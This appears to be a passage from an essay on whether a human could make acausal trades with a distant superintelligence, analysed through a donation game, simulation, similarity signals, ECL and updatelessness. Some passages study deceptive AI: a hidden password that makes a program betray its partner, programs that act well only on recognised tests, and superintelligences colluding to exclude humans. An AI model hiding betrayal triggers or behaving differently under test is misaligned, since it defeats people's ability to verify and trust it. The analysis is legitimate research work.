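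The donation game has a different obstacle. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes the best reply to what it sees, and the best reply to a gift is to give nothing in return. As in Drescher's problem, a superintelligence that reasons like this gets nothing from a human who foresees this. Its ability to simulate her gives her no evidence that it reasons differently.

So the stronger party's simulations are most useful when the human is the one who might cheat. If the human is the one taking the risk, as Alice is, she needs to simulate the stronger party.

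### What a simplified copy gets wrong

A human might still be able to run a simplified copy of a superintelligence. She can leave out one of its most complicated parts, its model of her, because she can supply her choice directly. The copy then only has to reproduce how the superintelligence responds once it has predicted that choice.

Suppose the copy is right 70% of the time about both keepers and cheats, and its errors are random. Her sensitivity is then 0.4, which is already enough. If the errors are also independent between runs, she can run the copy eleven times and go with the majority, which would make her right about 92% of the time and raise her sensitivity to about 0.84.

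Random errors do more damage when simulations are nested. Suppose the superintelligence simulates her perfectly and copies her choice, while she uses Oesterheld's program with *e* = 0.1 and a simulation of it that reports the wrong answer one time in ten. Each pass through her program adds another chance of an error, which every program above will copy. If *x* is the chance that she gives, then *x* = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*)), so *x* is about 0.68. Each party's expected payoff is about 1.36 instead of 2. Setting *e* to 0.5 shortens the chains and raises *x* to about 0.92, but she would then give to more than half of all cheats.

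Systematic errors are worse, because running the copy again doesn't remove them. A human who simplifies a mind will probably leave out the parts she doesn't understand, and in Soares's story the AI hid the password that made it betray her in those parts. Without them, the copy gives whether the real AI would cheat or keep the deal, so her sensitivity is zero, however accurate the copy is in other ways.

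She can't easily test for this kind of error. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake code or change its code after sharing it, and that more capable AI agents may be harder to fool with a simulation. A distant superintelligence hasn't supplied any code, so a copy of it, like a proof about it, is only as reliable as her evidence about which program the superintelligence runs.

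### Do perfect and imperfect simulations both fail?

In *Universes Out of Sync*, an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Heinen (2022) argues that acausal trade can't work with any kind of simulation. Heinen is arguing against the larger scenario in Alexander's essay, in which superintelligences in separate universes simulate each other and agree to merge their values.

Heinen argues that perfect simulations can't make acausal trade possible. The trade would require a superintelligence to observe its own perfect simulation of a universe. But that simulation would be qualitatively identical to a real universe, and real universes can't communicate with each other, so the superintelligence couldn't communicate with its simulation either.

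It is a mistake to treat isolation as an internal quality of a universe. If one copy of a book is in a locked vault and an identical copy is on your desk, you can learn what the first says by reading the second. Similarly, a superintelligence can observe a simulation on its own computer even if the universe the simulation resembles is out of reach. Heinen adds, correctly, that observing the simulation would change the observer's course, so a perfect simulation of the observer would have to include that change. This leads back to the regress, which programs like Oesterheld's avoid by not simulating everything every time.

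Heinen argues that small errors in an imperfect simulation grow, so the simulation diverges from the universe it simulates, and nobody can detect this without looking at the other universe. A simple mind simulating a complex one would also fall behind. To prevent this, the superintelligences would have to agree on a limit to their complexity, which they could do only through acausal trade.

In a single trade, it doesn't matter if the simulation runs slower than the original, because neither party is waiting for the other. A simulation that takes a million years is still useful if the human's civilisation lasts that long. Drift from the original matters only if it changes the answer. A simulated superintelligence might experience different weather and still follow the same rule about giving. Drift is more serious if the human starts the simulation from a universe's early history, because a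 small error could lead to a superintelligence with different goals, or to none at all.

The limit on complexity isn't necessary either, since a superintelligence could keep its rule for giving simple without anyone's agreement. But Heinen is right that errors would go undetected, so a human couldn't use experience to correct a systematic error in her copy.

Alexander doesn't expect humans to simulate superintelligences. In his scenario, mortals can become provisional members of the superintelligences' pact by doing what the superintelligences want in their own universe. The superintelligences might reward them by simulating copies of them as they die. Only the superintelligences run simulations, so the weaker party's lack of a model seems not to matter. But if a person would behave well with or without a reward, her behavior gives them no reason to reward her. Alexander suggests that the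 superintelligences would care about mortals anyway, partly because altruistic species would have built some of them. If so, they would be helping her out of goodwill, and she would get the same help without a trade.

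## Is partial information about the other agent enough?

Proofs and simulations both start from the other party's code. A human will rarely have all of a superintelligence's code, but she might have partial information, such as part of the design or an estimate of how similar its code is to her own program. A little such information can be enough for a trade, but only if the information depends on whether the superintelligence would give.

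### Agents that others can partly read

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) argues that accepting moral constraints can be rational even for someone who cares only about her own interests. It compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for itself, given what others do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone it believes is another constrained maximizer, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward one.

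Constrained maximizers would do better than straightforward maximizers if everyone could read everyone else's disposition perfectly, because others would cooperate only with constrained maximizers. They would do worse if nobody could read anyone's disposition. Gauthier thought real people were in between. He called them *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

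His condition for when the constrained disposition does better can be worked out for the donation game. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and both give, and let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer gives to a straightforward one by mistake. In all other meetings, nobody gives. If a share *r* of the population is constrained, a constrained maximizer expects a payoff of 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* and a straightforward one expects 3*rq*. The constrained disposition therefore does better only if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/(2*r*). Successful recognition has to be more than twice as likely as being fooled in an evenly divided population, and more than six times as likely if only one agent in ten is constrained.

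This condition is about a ratio, so it can hold even if recognition is rare. With *p* = 0.04, *q* = 0.01 and an even population, constrained maximizers do better although they cooperate only once in 25 meetings with each other. The earlier calculation required the weaker party's sensitivity to exceed a third because it assumed a keeper that gives without knowing whether the human will, and so loses 1 whenever she fails to recognise it, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximizers both hold back when recognition fails.

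A superintelligence that could foresee each human's choice exactly could do the same, by giving only to humans who were going to give. It would then expect 2*t* as a keeper and 3*f* as a cheat, so it would do better as a keeper whenever *t* was more than 1.5 times *f*. Very accurate prediction by the stronger party can therefore make up for some weakness in the human's model, but not if *t* equals *f*.

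### When a decision might leak

Halpern and Pass (2013) formalize translucency in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued brings a large penalty, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion might leak. If a firm expects its rival to hear about a planned lawsuit with probability *ε* and to sue in return, it does better not to sue when *ε* times the penalty exceeds the reward. In the donation game, refusing saves 1 and provoking a refusal loses 3, so *ε* must exceed a third. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

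Their general model gives each player beliefs about what the others would do if she changed her strategy, without modelling the leak itself. In ordinary game theory the others would keep their strategies, but translucent players might change theirs too. A choice is rational if no alternative looks better given these beliefs.

Halpern and Pass then work out which strategies people could play if everyone is rational, believes that the others would stay rational whatever she did, and so on. They find these strategies by elimination. At each stage, they delete any strategy whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Giving can bring 2 and refusing can bring 0, so giving survives. Refusing also survives, so mutual giving is consistent with the theory but doesn't follow from it.

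In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) use the same idea to explain why people in experiments cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Someone who considers cheating may worry that her guilt will show. They find that the idea accounts for many of the patterns in the prisoner's dilemma and several similar games.

A leak is a signal, however, and a causal decision theorist would also cooperate if she expected her rival to hear of her plans in time to respond. Parties to an acausal trade can't leak their plans to each other. The formal model could still describe them, because it allows any reason for a player to expect the other's choice to change with hers. But it doesn't require that expectation to be correct. A human who believed for no good reason that a distant superintelligence would match her choice would count as rational, even though she would lose 1.

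### A single number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked how little information two programs need about each other to cooperate. Each party submits a program, and before choosing, each program sees only one number measuring how much the two programs differ.

In their simplest example, each party picks a threshold, and its program gives if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise, which is drawn separately for each program and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both parties choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0, so the number never exceeds 1 and both programs always give.

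Suppose one party tries to take advantage by lowering its threshold to 0.9. The distance is now 0.1, so its program gives only if the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. The distance also makes the other program give less often, 90% of the time. The first party expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.9, which is less than the 2 it had before. The other party's giving falls by half as much as its own, and any ratio above a third is enough to deter it.

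This can still hold when the noise is much larger. If the noise ranged from 0 to 100, both parties could choose a threshold of 100 and always give. The shape of the noise can matter more than its size. If a gift is worth only twice what the giver loses and the noise follows a bell curve, neither party gives more than half the time in any equilibrium.

The parties do have to choose the same threshold. Any shared value from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium in the first example, so they could also get stuck at 0.5, where each gives half the time and expects a payoff of 1, or at 0, where neither gives. Two civilisations that can't communicate might well pick different thresholds.

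The main theorem is that programs that see only one number can support every outcome that programs with full access to the code can. For any outcome that leaves each party at least as well off as the worst the other could force on it, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The proof needs only two values, 0 if the other party submitted exactly the expected program and 1 otherwise. A program that sees a 1 punishes the other party.

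This works like CliqueBot, except that someone else compares the programs. The theorem shows that a program can act on very little information, but whoever produces the number may need to know a great deal about both programs. A human who received a reliable 0 or 1 about a superintelligence could trade with it, but she would have to trust the source.

A suitably chosen measure can support lopsided outcomes, in which one party gives more than the other. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium of a symmetric game, such as the donation game, gives both parties the same payoff if the measure treats them alike, rates exact copies as most similar and reveals little about programs that are very different. This is because a party that was getting less could submit a copy of the other's program.

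### Teaching programs to respond to similarity

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. They used a harder version of the game, in which a network cooperates to the degree that it reproduces a complicated mathematical function. Full cooperation lowers a network's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5. Each network gets −5 if both defect and −1 if both fully cooperate. Each network received a noisy measure of how differently the two behaved.

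When the networks started from random settings and took turns improving against each other, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. A network gains nothing by responding to similarity until its partner does so too, and neither is likely to start by chance.

The researchers then added a preliminary stage of training, in which each network learned to do well both against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. After this, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two networks in a pair usually did almost equally well.

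These results are encouraging, but the cooperation was fragile. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then quickly became less cooperative when they trained against each other. Telling a copy from a random network is also fairly easy, and Oesterheld and colleagues warn that learning to do so may not prepare a network to tell a cooperative partner from an uncooperative one that has also been trained. A human facing a superintelligence would have to make the second distinction.

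### A belief that depends on the other program

Duclaux and colleagues model partial information more generally. Each program receives a belief about its partner instead of the partner's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the partner might be, and a fixed rule determines the belief from the partner's actual program.

At one extreme, the belief always assigns probability 1 to the partner's true program. Each program then has as much information as it would get from reading the other's code, so programs like DupocBot can cooperate. At the other extreme, the belief is the same whatever the partner's program is. Choosing a program then amounts to choosing whether to give, and the only equilibrium of the donation game is mutual refusal.

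Many rules between these extremes are no better than having no information. Suppose a party can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its partner but acts however the party likes. Duclaux and colleagues call this having *undetectable deviations*, and they prove that such a party makes its best reply in every equilibrium where neither side randomises between programs. In the donation game, the best reply is to refuse. If the party's program gave, the party could save 1 by swapping in a lookalike that refused, and its partner would respond the same way. Giving therefore can't be part of such an equilibrium.

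The theorem applies even if only one party has this freedom. A superintelligence might be able to read every line of the human's program, but if the human can't detect the superintelligence's deviations, it refuses, and the human then does better to refuse too.

The amount of information matters less than what it is about. If the partner is equally likely to be any of eight programs, four keepers and four cheats, identifying it takes three yes-or-no answers. A signal that narrows the partner down to two programs supplies two of those answers, but it is useless for trade if the remaining pair always consists of one keeper and one cheat. A signal that reveals only whether the partner is a keeper supplies just one answer, yet it gives the human a sensitivity of 1.

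### How much transparency did the simulated programs need?

Duclaux and colleagues tested their model on the eight kinds of program from their simulations of full transparency, again with the donation game's payoffs. Each program gives if it thinks it is likely enough to have met a program it would give to if it knew which program it was. The required probability is its level of *caution*. A DupocBot that decides this way can lose to cheats because it may be wrong about which program it has met.

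In these experiments, a program's belief spreads probability over its partner's true program and others that resemble it. Duclaux and colleagues tried two measures of resemblance. One counts how many of the eight possible partners two programs treat differently, and the other compares the structure of their code. They also varied the *transparency* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that the belief removes on average. The table shows the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full mutual giving appeared.

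| Caution | Beliefs based on similar behaviour | Beliefs based on similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at these thresholds is abrupt. At a caution of 0.8, with beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual refusal. At 0.48, full giving becomes an equilibrium, and every population reached it in simulations where programs with higher payoffs became more common over time. Mutual refusal is still an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population ended there once full giving was possible. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual refusal except in three narrow ranges, where they cycled endlessly and both programs in a pair gave about a fifth of the time.

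Less cautious programs need less information. Those with a caution of 0.5 need very little, partly because the list of programs is fixed, so nobody can write a new cheat that imitates a cooperative program. Programs with a caution of 1 need full transparency because they give only if they are certain. This suggests that a human who insists on certainty about a superintelligence will struggle to trade with it.

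The exact figures depend on the choice of eight programs and on the earlier assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, full giving still appears at high transparency, but for the more cautious programs it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. Duclaux and colleagues have no general proof that more transparency leads to more cooperation.

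### Who controls the signal?

Duclaux and colleagues imagine a designer who decides what each program learns about the other. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a mediator who reports how similar the programs are, or agents who can see that their programs come from the same code base. A human in contact with a superintelligence might have none of these, and would then depend on what it chose to show her.

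A superintelligence that would keep its side of the trade usually has a reason to make itself easy to understand, as Soares pointed out. If it can produce evidence that a cheat can't, then any superintelligence that shows the human no such evidence is probably a cheat.

But a keeper might not want her to know everything. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a sender who can reveal hard evidence about itself but would lose by being fully known, because the receiver would then offer terms no better for it than walking away. A superintelligence could be in this position. Her gift is worth 3 to it, so it would still gain slightly by giving up 2.9 in return. If she knew that and could commit to a demand, she could ask for nearly all the gains from the trade. The superintelligence would rather prove that it keeps its bargains and hide how much it would give up.

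*From Design to Disclosure* proves that a sender like this does about as well as if it could commit beforehand to a rule for what it will reveal. In some equilibria, though, the sender is worse off than if it had no evidence to offer. This might happen here because a superintelligence that can prove its limits may look suspicious if it doesn't.

One solution, which Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton worked on in 2023, is to disclose information only on certain conditions. A superintelligence might, for example, reveal its limits only to a human whose program would not use them to demand more. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that their approach requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. The approach would also be of little use to a human who couldn't understand the superintelligence's code.

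A superintelligence might therefore reveal only part of its program. Suppose it shows the human a component that gives whenever she would give, and hides the rest. As in Soares's password story, a hidden line could make the program betray her, and she would see the same thing with or without it. The superintelligence can then deviate without detection, so by Duclaux and colleagues' theorem it refuses.

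Testing has the same weakness. If the human tests a program on a set of cases, the program can behave well in those and differently in all the others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish a test from a real case.

### When there is no signal

None of these signals can reach a party so far away that light can't cross the distance. A human could still have detailed beliefs about a superintelligence there. She might study how intelligent life tends to evolve, what sorts of AI it builds and how those AIs reason, and conclude that 70% of superintelligences are keepers. But she would reach the same conclusion whether the one she hoped to trade with was a keeper or a cheat, so the two are left with the original donation game, in which nobody gives.

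A distant superintelligence can't solve the problem by conforming to her expectations either. It could work out what a human would expect of it and become exactly that, which would make her expectation true. But she would have expected the same thing whatever it became, so it would have done just as well by becoming something else.

This argument relies on theorems about the people who submit the programs. The theorems assume that if one person switched programs, the other's choice would stay the same, an assumption that not every decision theorist accepts. Oesterheld and colleagues take the point of view of the people submitting the programs partly to avoid the philosophical disputes about Newcomb's problem. Those disputes are hard to avoid in an acausal trade, because nobody submits a program on the agents' behalf.

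If the human and the superintelligence decide by working through the same argument from the same premises, her belief about what it will do can vary with its disposition without any signal between them. The two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 can each know the other's answer in this way. Whether the argument favours giving or refusing, the superintelligence does what it favours, and she expects it to.

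But she can deduce only what follows from premises they share. A programmer on the superintelligence's home planet may have made a mistake, or its makers may have rewarded it for cheating strangers. She couldn't deduce either, so she couldn't distinguish two superintelligences that differed only in such details. Where those details determine whether it gives, she should keep her 1 unless she has a reason to give that doesn't depend on telling the two apart.

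## Can similar reasoning take the place of a model?

A human might have such a reason if her choice were evidence about the superintelligence's. She wouldn't need its code, a simulation of it or a signal from it. If the two tend to reach the same answer to the same question, her decision to give suggests that it has decided to give too.

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld built a broader proposal on this idea and called it multiverse-wide superrationality, after Hofstadter's term. People now usually call it *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL. The core idea, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, is that a very large universe probably contains many agents very similar to you, and by doing things that are good for them, you learn that they do things that are good for you.

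ECL requires much less knowledge of the partner than the trades in earlier sections. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections*, in classic acausal trade you usually want to verify that your partner is cooperating, but in ECL you don't. Learning a lot about the partner may even do harm.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works through the donation game with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice thinks Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to give if she gives than if she refuses, and Bob thinks the same about her. Each therefore expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 by giving. In general, if giving raises the probability that the other player gives by *d*, the expected gain is 3*d* − 1, so giving is worthwhile only if *d* is more than a third.

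From the superintelligence's side, *d* is the same quantity as the human's sensitivity. In earlier sections, she could become sensitive only by learning something about the superintelligence, but here she might be sensitive simply because she reasons the way it does.

The two parties may disagree about *d*. Finnveden writes of each party's perceived *influence* on the other, but the word refers only to evidence, since nothing passes between them. If one party can adjust the size of its gift, some deal is worthwhile for both whenever the product of the two influences and the two gifts' benefits per unit given up is greater than 1. In the donation game, each gift brings a benefit of 3 per unit given up, so the product of the two influences must exceed one ninth.

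Suppose a human thinks her choice shifts the probability that a superintelligence cooperates by only 20 percentage points, while the superintelligence thinks its choice shifts the probability that she cooperates by 90. The product of these shifts, 0.18, is large enough for a trade in which each unit given up brings the other party three. If she gives up 1 to bring it 3, and it gives up 2 to bring her 6, she expects a net gain of 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2, and it expects 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. A stronger party that sees a close link can therefore give more to make the trade worthwhile for a weaker party that sees a faint one.

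The "large worlds" part of ECL relaxes the condition further. Finnveden imagines huge numbers of paperclip maximizers and staple maximizers. A paperclip maximizer can make six staples with the resources for one paperclip, while a staple maximizer can make one paperclip with the resources for one staple. Each agent's choice shifts the choices of the other kind by 10 percentage points. For a single pair, 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 is 0.06, which is less than 1, so no deal is possible.

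But a paperclip maximizer that decides to make staples also learns that other paperclip maximizers are more likely to do so. If its choice makes them 20 percentage points more likely to switch, almost all of the loss is paperclips that the others don't make. The gains and losses now both involve enormous numbers of agents, so only the ratio of its influence on the other side to its influence on its own side matters. Finnveden's product becomes (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 = 1.5, and the deal works.

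In the donation game with equal numbers on each side, a human's side therefore gains from her giving only if her choice is more than a third as much evidence about superintelligences as about other civilisations like hers. If her giving makes each superintelligence 1 percentage point more likely to give and each human-like civilisation 2 points more likely, then for every hundred of each, her side gives up 2 more units and receives 3 more. In a single trade, a 1-point influence would be far too small to make giving worthwhile. The calculation assumes that she counts gains and losses in places she will never see, and that everyone on a side is in the same situation and knows it.

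### Agreeing on terms without talking

Two parties who reason alike still have to settle on the same bargain. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats this as a bargaining problem in which nobody is sure of the others' values or circumstances. It shows that the cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities to reach an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose instead that one cooperator stops making paperclips when another paperclip would use the material for two staples, and a second stops when another would use the material for one. If the first made one fewer paperclip and the second made one more, together they would make the same number of paperclips and one more staple.

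This leaves open what the weights should be. Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise implicitly by putting all the utilities on a common scale and adding them up. He suggests that the parties might converge on the *Nash bargaining solution*, the outcome that maximises the product of their gains.

Finnveden's example shows how much room there is for disagreement. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can send Alice any amount he likes, and each has a 50-percentage-point influence on the other's choice. Both expect to gain if Bob sends between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, because each then expects to gain about 17 cents. Maximising the product of their expected gains would give $2.25 instead. Both answers are reasonable, so two civilisations that can't communicate might pick different ones.

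Treutlein uses *dependency equilibria*, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn described in 2007, to describe what evidential reasoners could settle on. In such an equilibrium, each party evaluates each of its possible acts by how likely the others' acts are given that act, and picks the best. Treutlein proves that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual giving in the donation game is one, because each party may believe that if it refuses, the other will refuse too. Mutual refusal is also one, because each party may believe that if it gives, the other will still refuse. The theory takes the link between the choices as given, so a human can't use it to work out how closely her choice is linked to a superintelligence's.

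### Is a human's choice evidence about a superintelligence's?

The decisions of a human and a superintelligence might be linked because the question they face is so abstract. Finnveden proposes that an agent look for a joint policy for everyone who is trying to decide what to do, under which each would expect to do better than by simply pursuing its own values. The agent then does its part in that policy. The argument for deciding this way involves no facts about human brains, paperclips, or how many galaxies anyone controls. A human and a superintelligence who consider it are therefore considering the same argument, and the choice to follow it might be closely analogous for both.

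This can work even if the human reasons much less well than the superintelligence. Suppose the argument for giving is equally likely to be sound or unsound. The superintelligence always judges it correctly, giving if it is sound and refusing otherwise, while the human judges it correctly 70% of the time and acts on her judgment. The probability that the superintelligence gives is then 0.7 if she gives and 0.3 if she refuses. The difference is 0.4, just above the one third she needs.

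However, the evidence is weaker if the answer seems obvious beforehand. If she starts out 90% sure that the argument is sound, finding it persuasive raises this to about 95%, and finding it unpersuasive lowers it to about 79%. That 16-point difference is too small, so she would do better to keep her 1 and expect a gift regardless. Asking whether the argument is sound is also somewhat circular, since it is sound only if enough of those who consider it reach the same conclusion.

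The example also assumed that the superintelligence's choice depends on the argument she considered. Finnveden asks whether a well-meant approximation is evidence that others use much more advanced versions, and what happens if more sophisticated agents change the procedure a lot on reflection. If there were only a 60% chance that the superintelligence's choice depended on that argument, and it otherwise decided on unrelated grounds, the difference would fall from 0.4 to 0.24. A human who judges correctly 70% of the time would need to be more than 83% sure that the superintelligence is answering the same question.

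Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* gives two reasons to doubt that similar reasoning can take the place of a model. AI minds probably differ from human minds more than evolved aliens' minds do, and AIs probably face different decisions. His doubts mainly concern misaligned AIs, whose values are far from what their makers intended. An AI that shares its makers' values raises fewer problems, because helping it amounts to helping the species that built it. He is unsure whether human choices are any evidence about distant misaligned AIs, and he would be surprised if ECL told humans to weigh such an AI's values more than half as much as their own. In the donation game the weight has to exceed a third, so his doubts don't settle the question.

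A human's choice might occasionally be better evidence about the average AI than about the average person. This could happen if she follows evidential decision theory and believes that few people do but many AIs do. Finnveden adds that the AIs would then see themselves as having correspondingly little influence over people, so this wouldn't make a deal much easier.

A further objection comes from DiGiovanni (2025), whose *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, a human's decision to give is mostly evidence that others who share her values are giving too. This lowers the ratio that made the large-worlds version look easy. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably can't guide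 advanced superintelligences either.

Finnveden considered the same objection for people with different moral outlooks and reached a less firm conclusion. The argument for cooperating is much the same whatever one's values are, which is a reason to think values shouldn't matter much. But people learn how others respond to such arguments mostly by observing their decisions, and any one decision may be the strongest evidence about people who resemble the decider, perhaps in values too. He guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. At 10%, a gift would have to bring the recipient more than ten times what the giver loses to be worthwhile. Since this is a guess about fellow humans, the figure for a superintelligence is presumably lower.

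Experiments don't help much in judging whether similarity can survive a difference in ability. Oesterheld and colleagues trained networks to respond to similarity, but the networks practised on exact copies of themselves, which were equally able.

Superintelligences may also resemble each other more than they resemble humans, and use this to leave humans out. Finnveden describes a game in which *i* and *j* can each press a button that takes $1 from the presser and $1 from a third player, *k*, and gives $3 to the other of the two. If both press, *i* and *j* each gain $2 and *k* loses $2. *k* also has a button, which takes $1 from *k* and gives $1 to each of the others. If all three press, *i* and *j* gain $3 each and *k* loses $3. The total gain is then only $3, so no transfer of money could spare *k* a loss and still leave *i* and *j* with the $4 they can share without *k*. *i* and *j* can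 each reason that if they cut *k* out, the other probably will too, which is all they want from the other. Their similar reasoning lets them cooperate, but at the expense of *k*, who reasons differently.

### When the superintelligence already knows

Even if the human and the superintelligence reason alike, there is a problem if the superintelligence can predict her.

1. Before it predicts her, the superintelligence is unsure whether she will give. Its own choice is evidence about hers, and if the evidence is strong enough it has a reason to give.
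2. It works out what she will do. Suppose it learns that she gives.
3. It is now certain that she gives, whether it gives or refuses. Its choice no longer tells it anything about hers, so *d* is zero.
4. Refusing is now better by 1, as it would also have been if it had learned that she refuses. So it refuses.
5. She can foresee this, so she refuses too, and both get 0.

Philosophers say that the prediction *screens off* the superintelligence's choice from hers. This is Drescher's problem again, but here it arises from evidence instead of proof.

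The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the superintelligence considers itself equally likely to give or refuse. If it is 95% sure that the human will give, its choice can shift the probability that she gives by at most 10 percentage points, from 90% if it refuses to 100% if it gives. Once it is more than about 83% sure of her choice, the shift can't exceed about 33 points. A superintelligence that predicts humans even moderately well therefore has no evidential reason to give to them.

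Third parties might help when influence between two agents runs only one way. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example with Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice's choice shifts the probability of Bob's by 50 percentage points, Bob's does the same to Carol's, and Carol's to Alice's, but none of them has any influence in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice sends Carol the money, that is evidence that Bob sends it to Alice, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. She gains nothing by sending it to Bob, because that would only be evidence that Bob sends it to Carol. Each therefore sends money to the person who can influence them, paying $1 and receiving $3.

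So a superintelligence that has no direct influence on a human could still have a reason to help her, if her choice is evidence about its choice and a chain of influence leads from it back to her. But somewhere in that chain, a superintelligence has to influence someone who isn't one. If every superintelligence can already predict every civilisation like ours, that link is missing and the chain can't reach her.

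For an evidential reasoner, the kind of information matters more than the amount. Suppose Alice and Bob can each easily check whether their influence on each other is 50 points or only 10, and the two are equally likely. If both give without checking, each expects 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.1. If both check and give only when the influence is 50, each expects 0.25 minus the effort of checking. Learning how similar your partner is can therefore make a trade possible, while learning what your partner has chosen makes it impossible, which is probably why information about a partner can seem both essential and harmful. However, Finnveden's results on gathering evidence mostly assume that neither party can predict the other, and this hardly fits a superintelligence and a human.

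### Deciding as if one didn't know

The superintelligence in the five steps could do better by following the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about her. An agent that decides this way is *updateless*.

The human who judges the argument correctly 70% of the time gives with probability 0.7 if the superintelligence adopts the policy of giving to those who give, and with probability 0.3 if it adopts the policy of never giving. The first policy has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for the superintelligence and the second 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so it adopts the first. It later gives to her even though it knows by then that it could keep her gift and give nothing in return.

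She can count on this only if she believes the superintelligence is updateless in the right way, and an evidential reasoner won't necessarily make itself that way. Finnveden imagines Alice and Bob each building an agent to play a game in which paying $1 sends the other $10. Alice can build an agent that always refuses, or an updateless one whose choice would almost certainly match that of any updateless agent Bob builds. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob builds one. The updateless agent would pay, expecting 0.5 × 10 − 1 = $4. But Alice's own choice of what to build is no evidence about what Bob's agent will do, so she concludes that paying would only waste $1 and builds the agent that refuses.

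Finnveden suspects that this holds generally. An evidential reasoner wants its future self to help those whose choices were linked to its own when it made the change, not those who become linked to it later. A superintelligence that could already predict humans when it settled on its policy would therefore have no reason to include them. That could easily happen, because an AI trained on its makers' writings learns a great deal about evolved creatures before it can think about policies.

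It is also unclear which of its conclusions the superintelligence should ignore. It has to know that humans exist and what they want, or it can't give them anything useful. But it has to set aside its conclusion about whether they give anything. If humans are far away, it reached all these conclusions by the same kind of calculation. According to Finnveden, nobody has yet formalised a decision theory under which learning something can't leave an agent worse off. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and humans are more competent.

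Being updateless can keep knowledge from destroying a link between the two choices, but it doesn't create one. The human still has to reason enough like the superintelligence, and the superintelligence has to have decided how to treat her before it knew what she would do, or as if it didn't yet know. In the example, she has a 70% chance of being right about the argument when she gives, and a superintelligence that isn't updateless gives her nothing. Her gift is worth making only if she is more than about 48% sure that the superintelligence is updateless in this way.

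## Can one trade with a class of agents instead of one that one understands?

A human who can't tell whether a particular superintelligence would return her gift may still know something about superintelligences in general. An insurer can't say which of its customers will crash their cars next year, but it can estimate how many will and set its prices accordingly. The human could likewise estimate how common each kind of superintelligence is, and give if the average return is high enough. Fox points out that people make similar estimates about each other. They know that there are others with goals, circumstances and minds like theirs, even if they haven't heard of any particular trading partner.

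*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, treats an acausal trade as a bet. Any trading partner might fail to deliver, and a buyer who is less sure of delivery will offer less. On this view, trading with a distant superintelligence differs from ordinary trade mainly in that the evidence is weaker.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

Suppose that, besides keepers and cheats, there are benefactors, which give no matter what the human does. The table shows her expected payoff from the donation game in two populations.

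| Keepers | Benefactors | Cheats | Her return from giving | Her return from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If she gives, she has a 60% chance of getting a gift back in either population. But in the second, she would have received most of those gifts anyway, so she is better off refusing. Benefactors and cheats treat her the same whatever she does, so only the keepers matter to her decision. Giving is worthwhile if they make up more than a third of the population. As before, doubt about whether any superintelligence exists lowers the keepers' share in proportion.

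She must also know what the keepers want. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* imagines a student of history who learns that an old civilisation wanted apples in particular places and would donate to charity in exchange. The student guesses that the civilisation's descendants still do this, and leaves an apple in the right spot. One commenter replies that half of the civilisations that care about that spot might want it empty. Another compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which considers one god and ignores the many others who might make incompatible demands.

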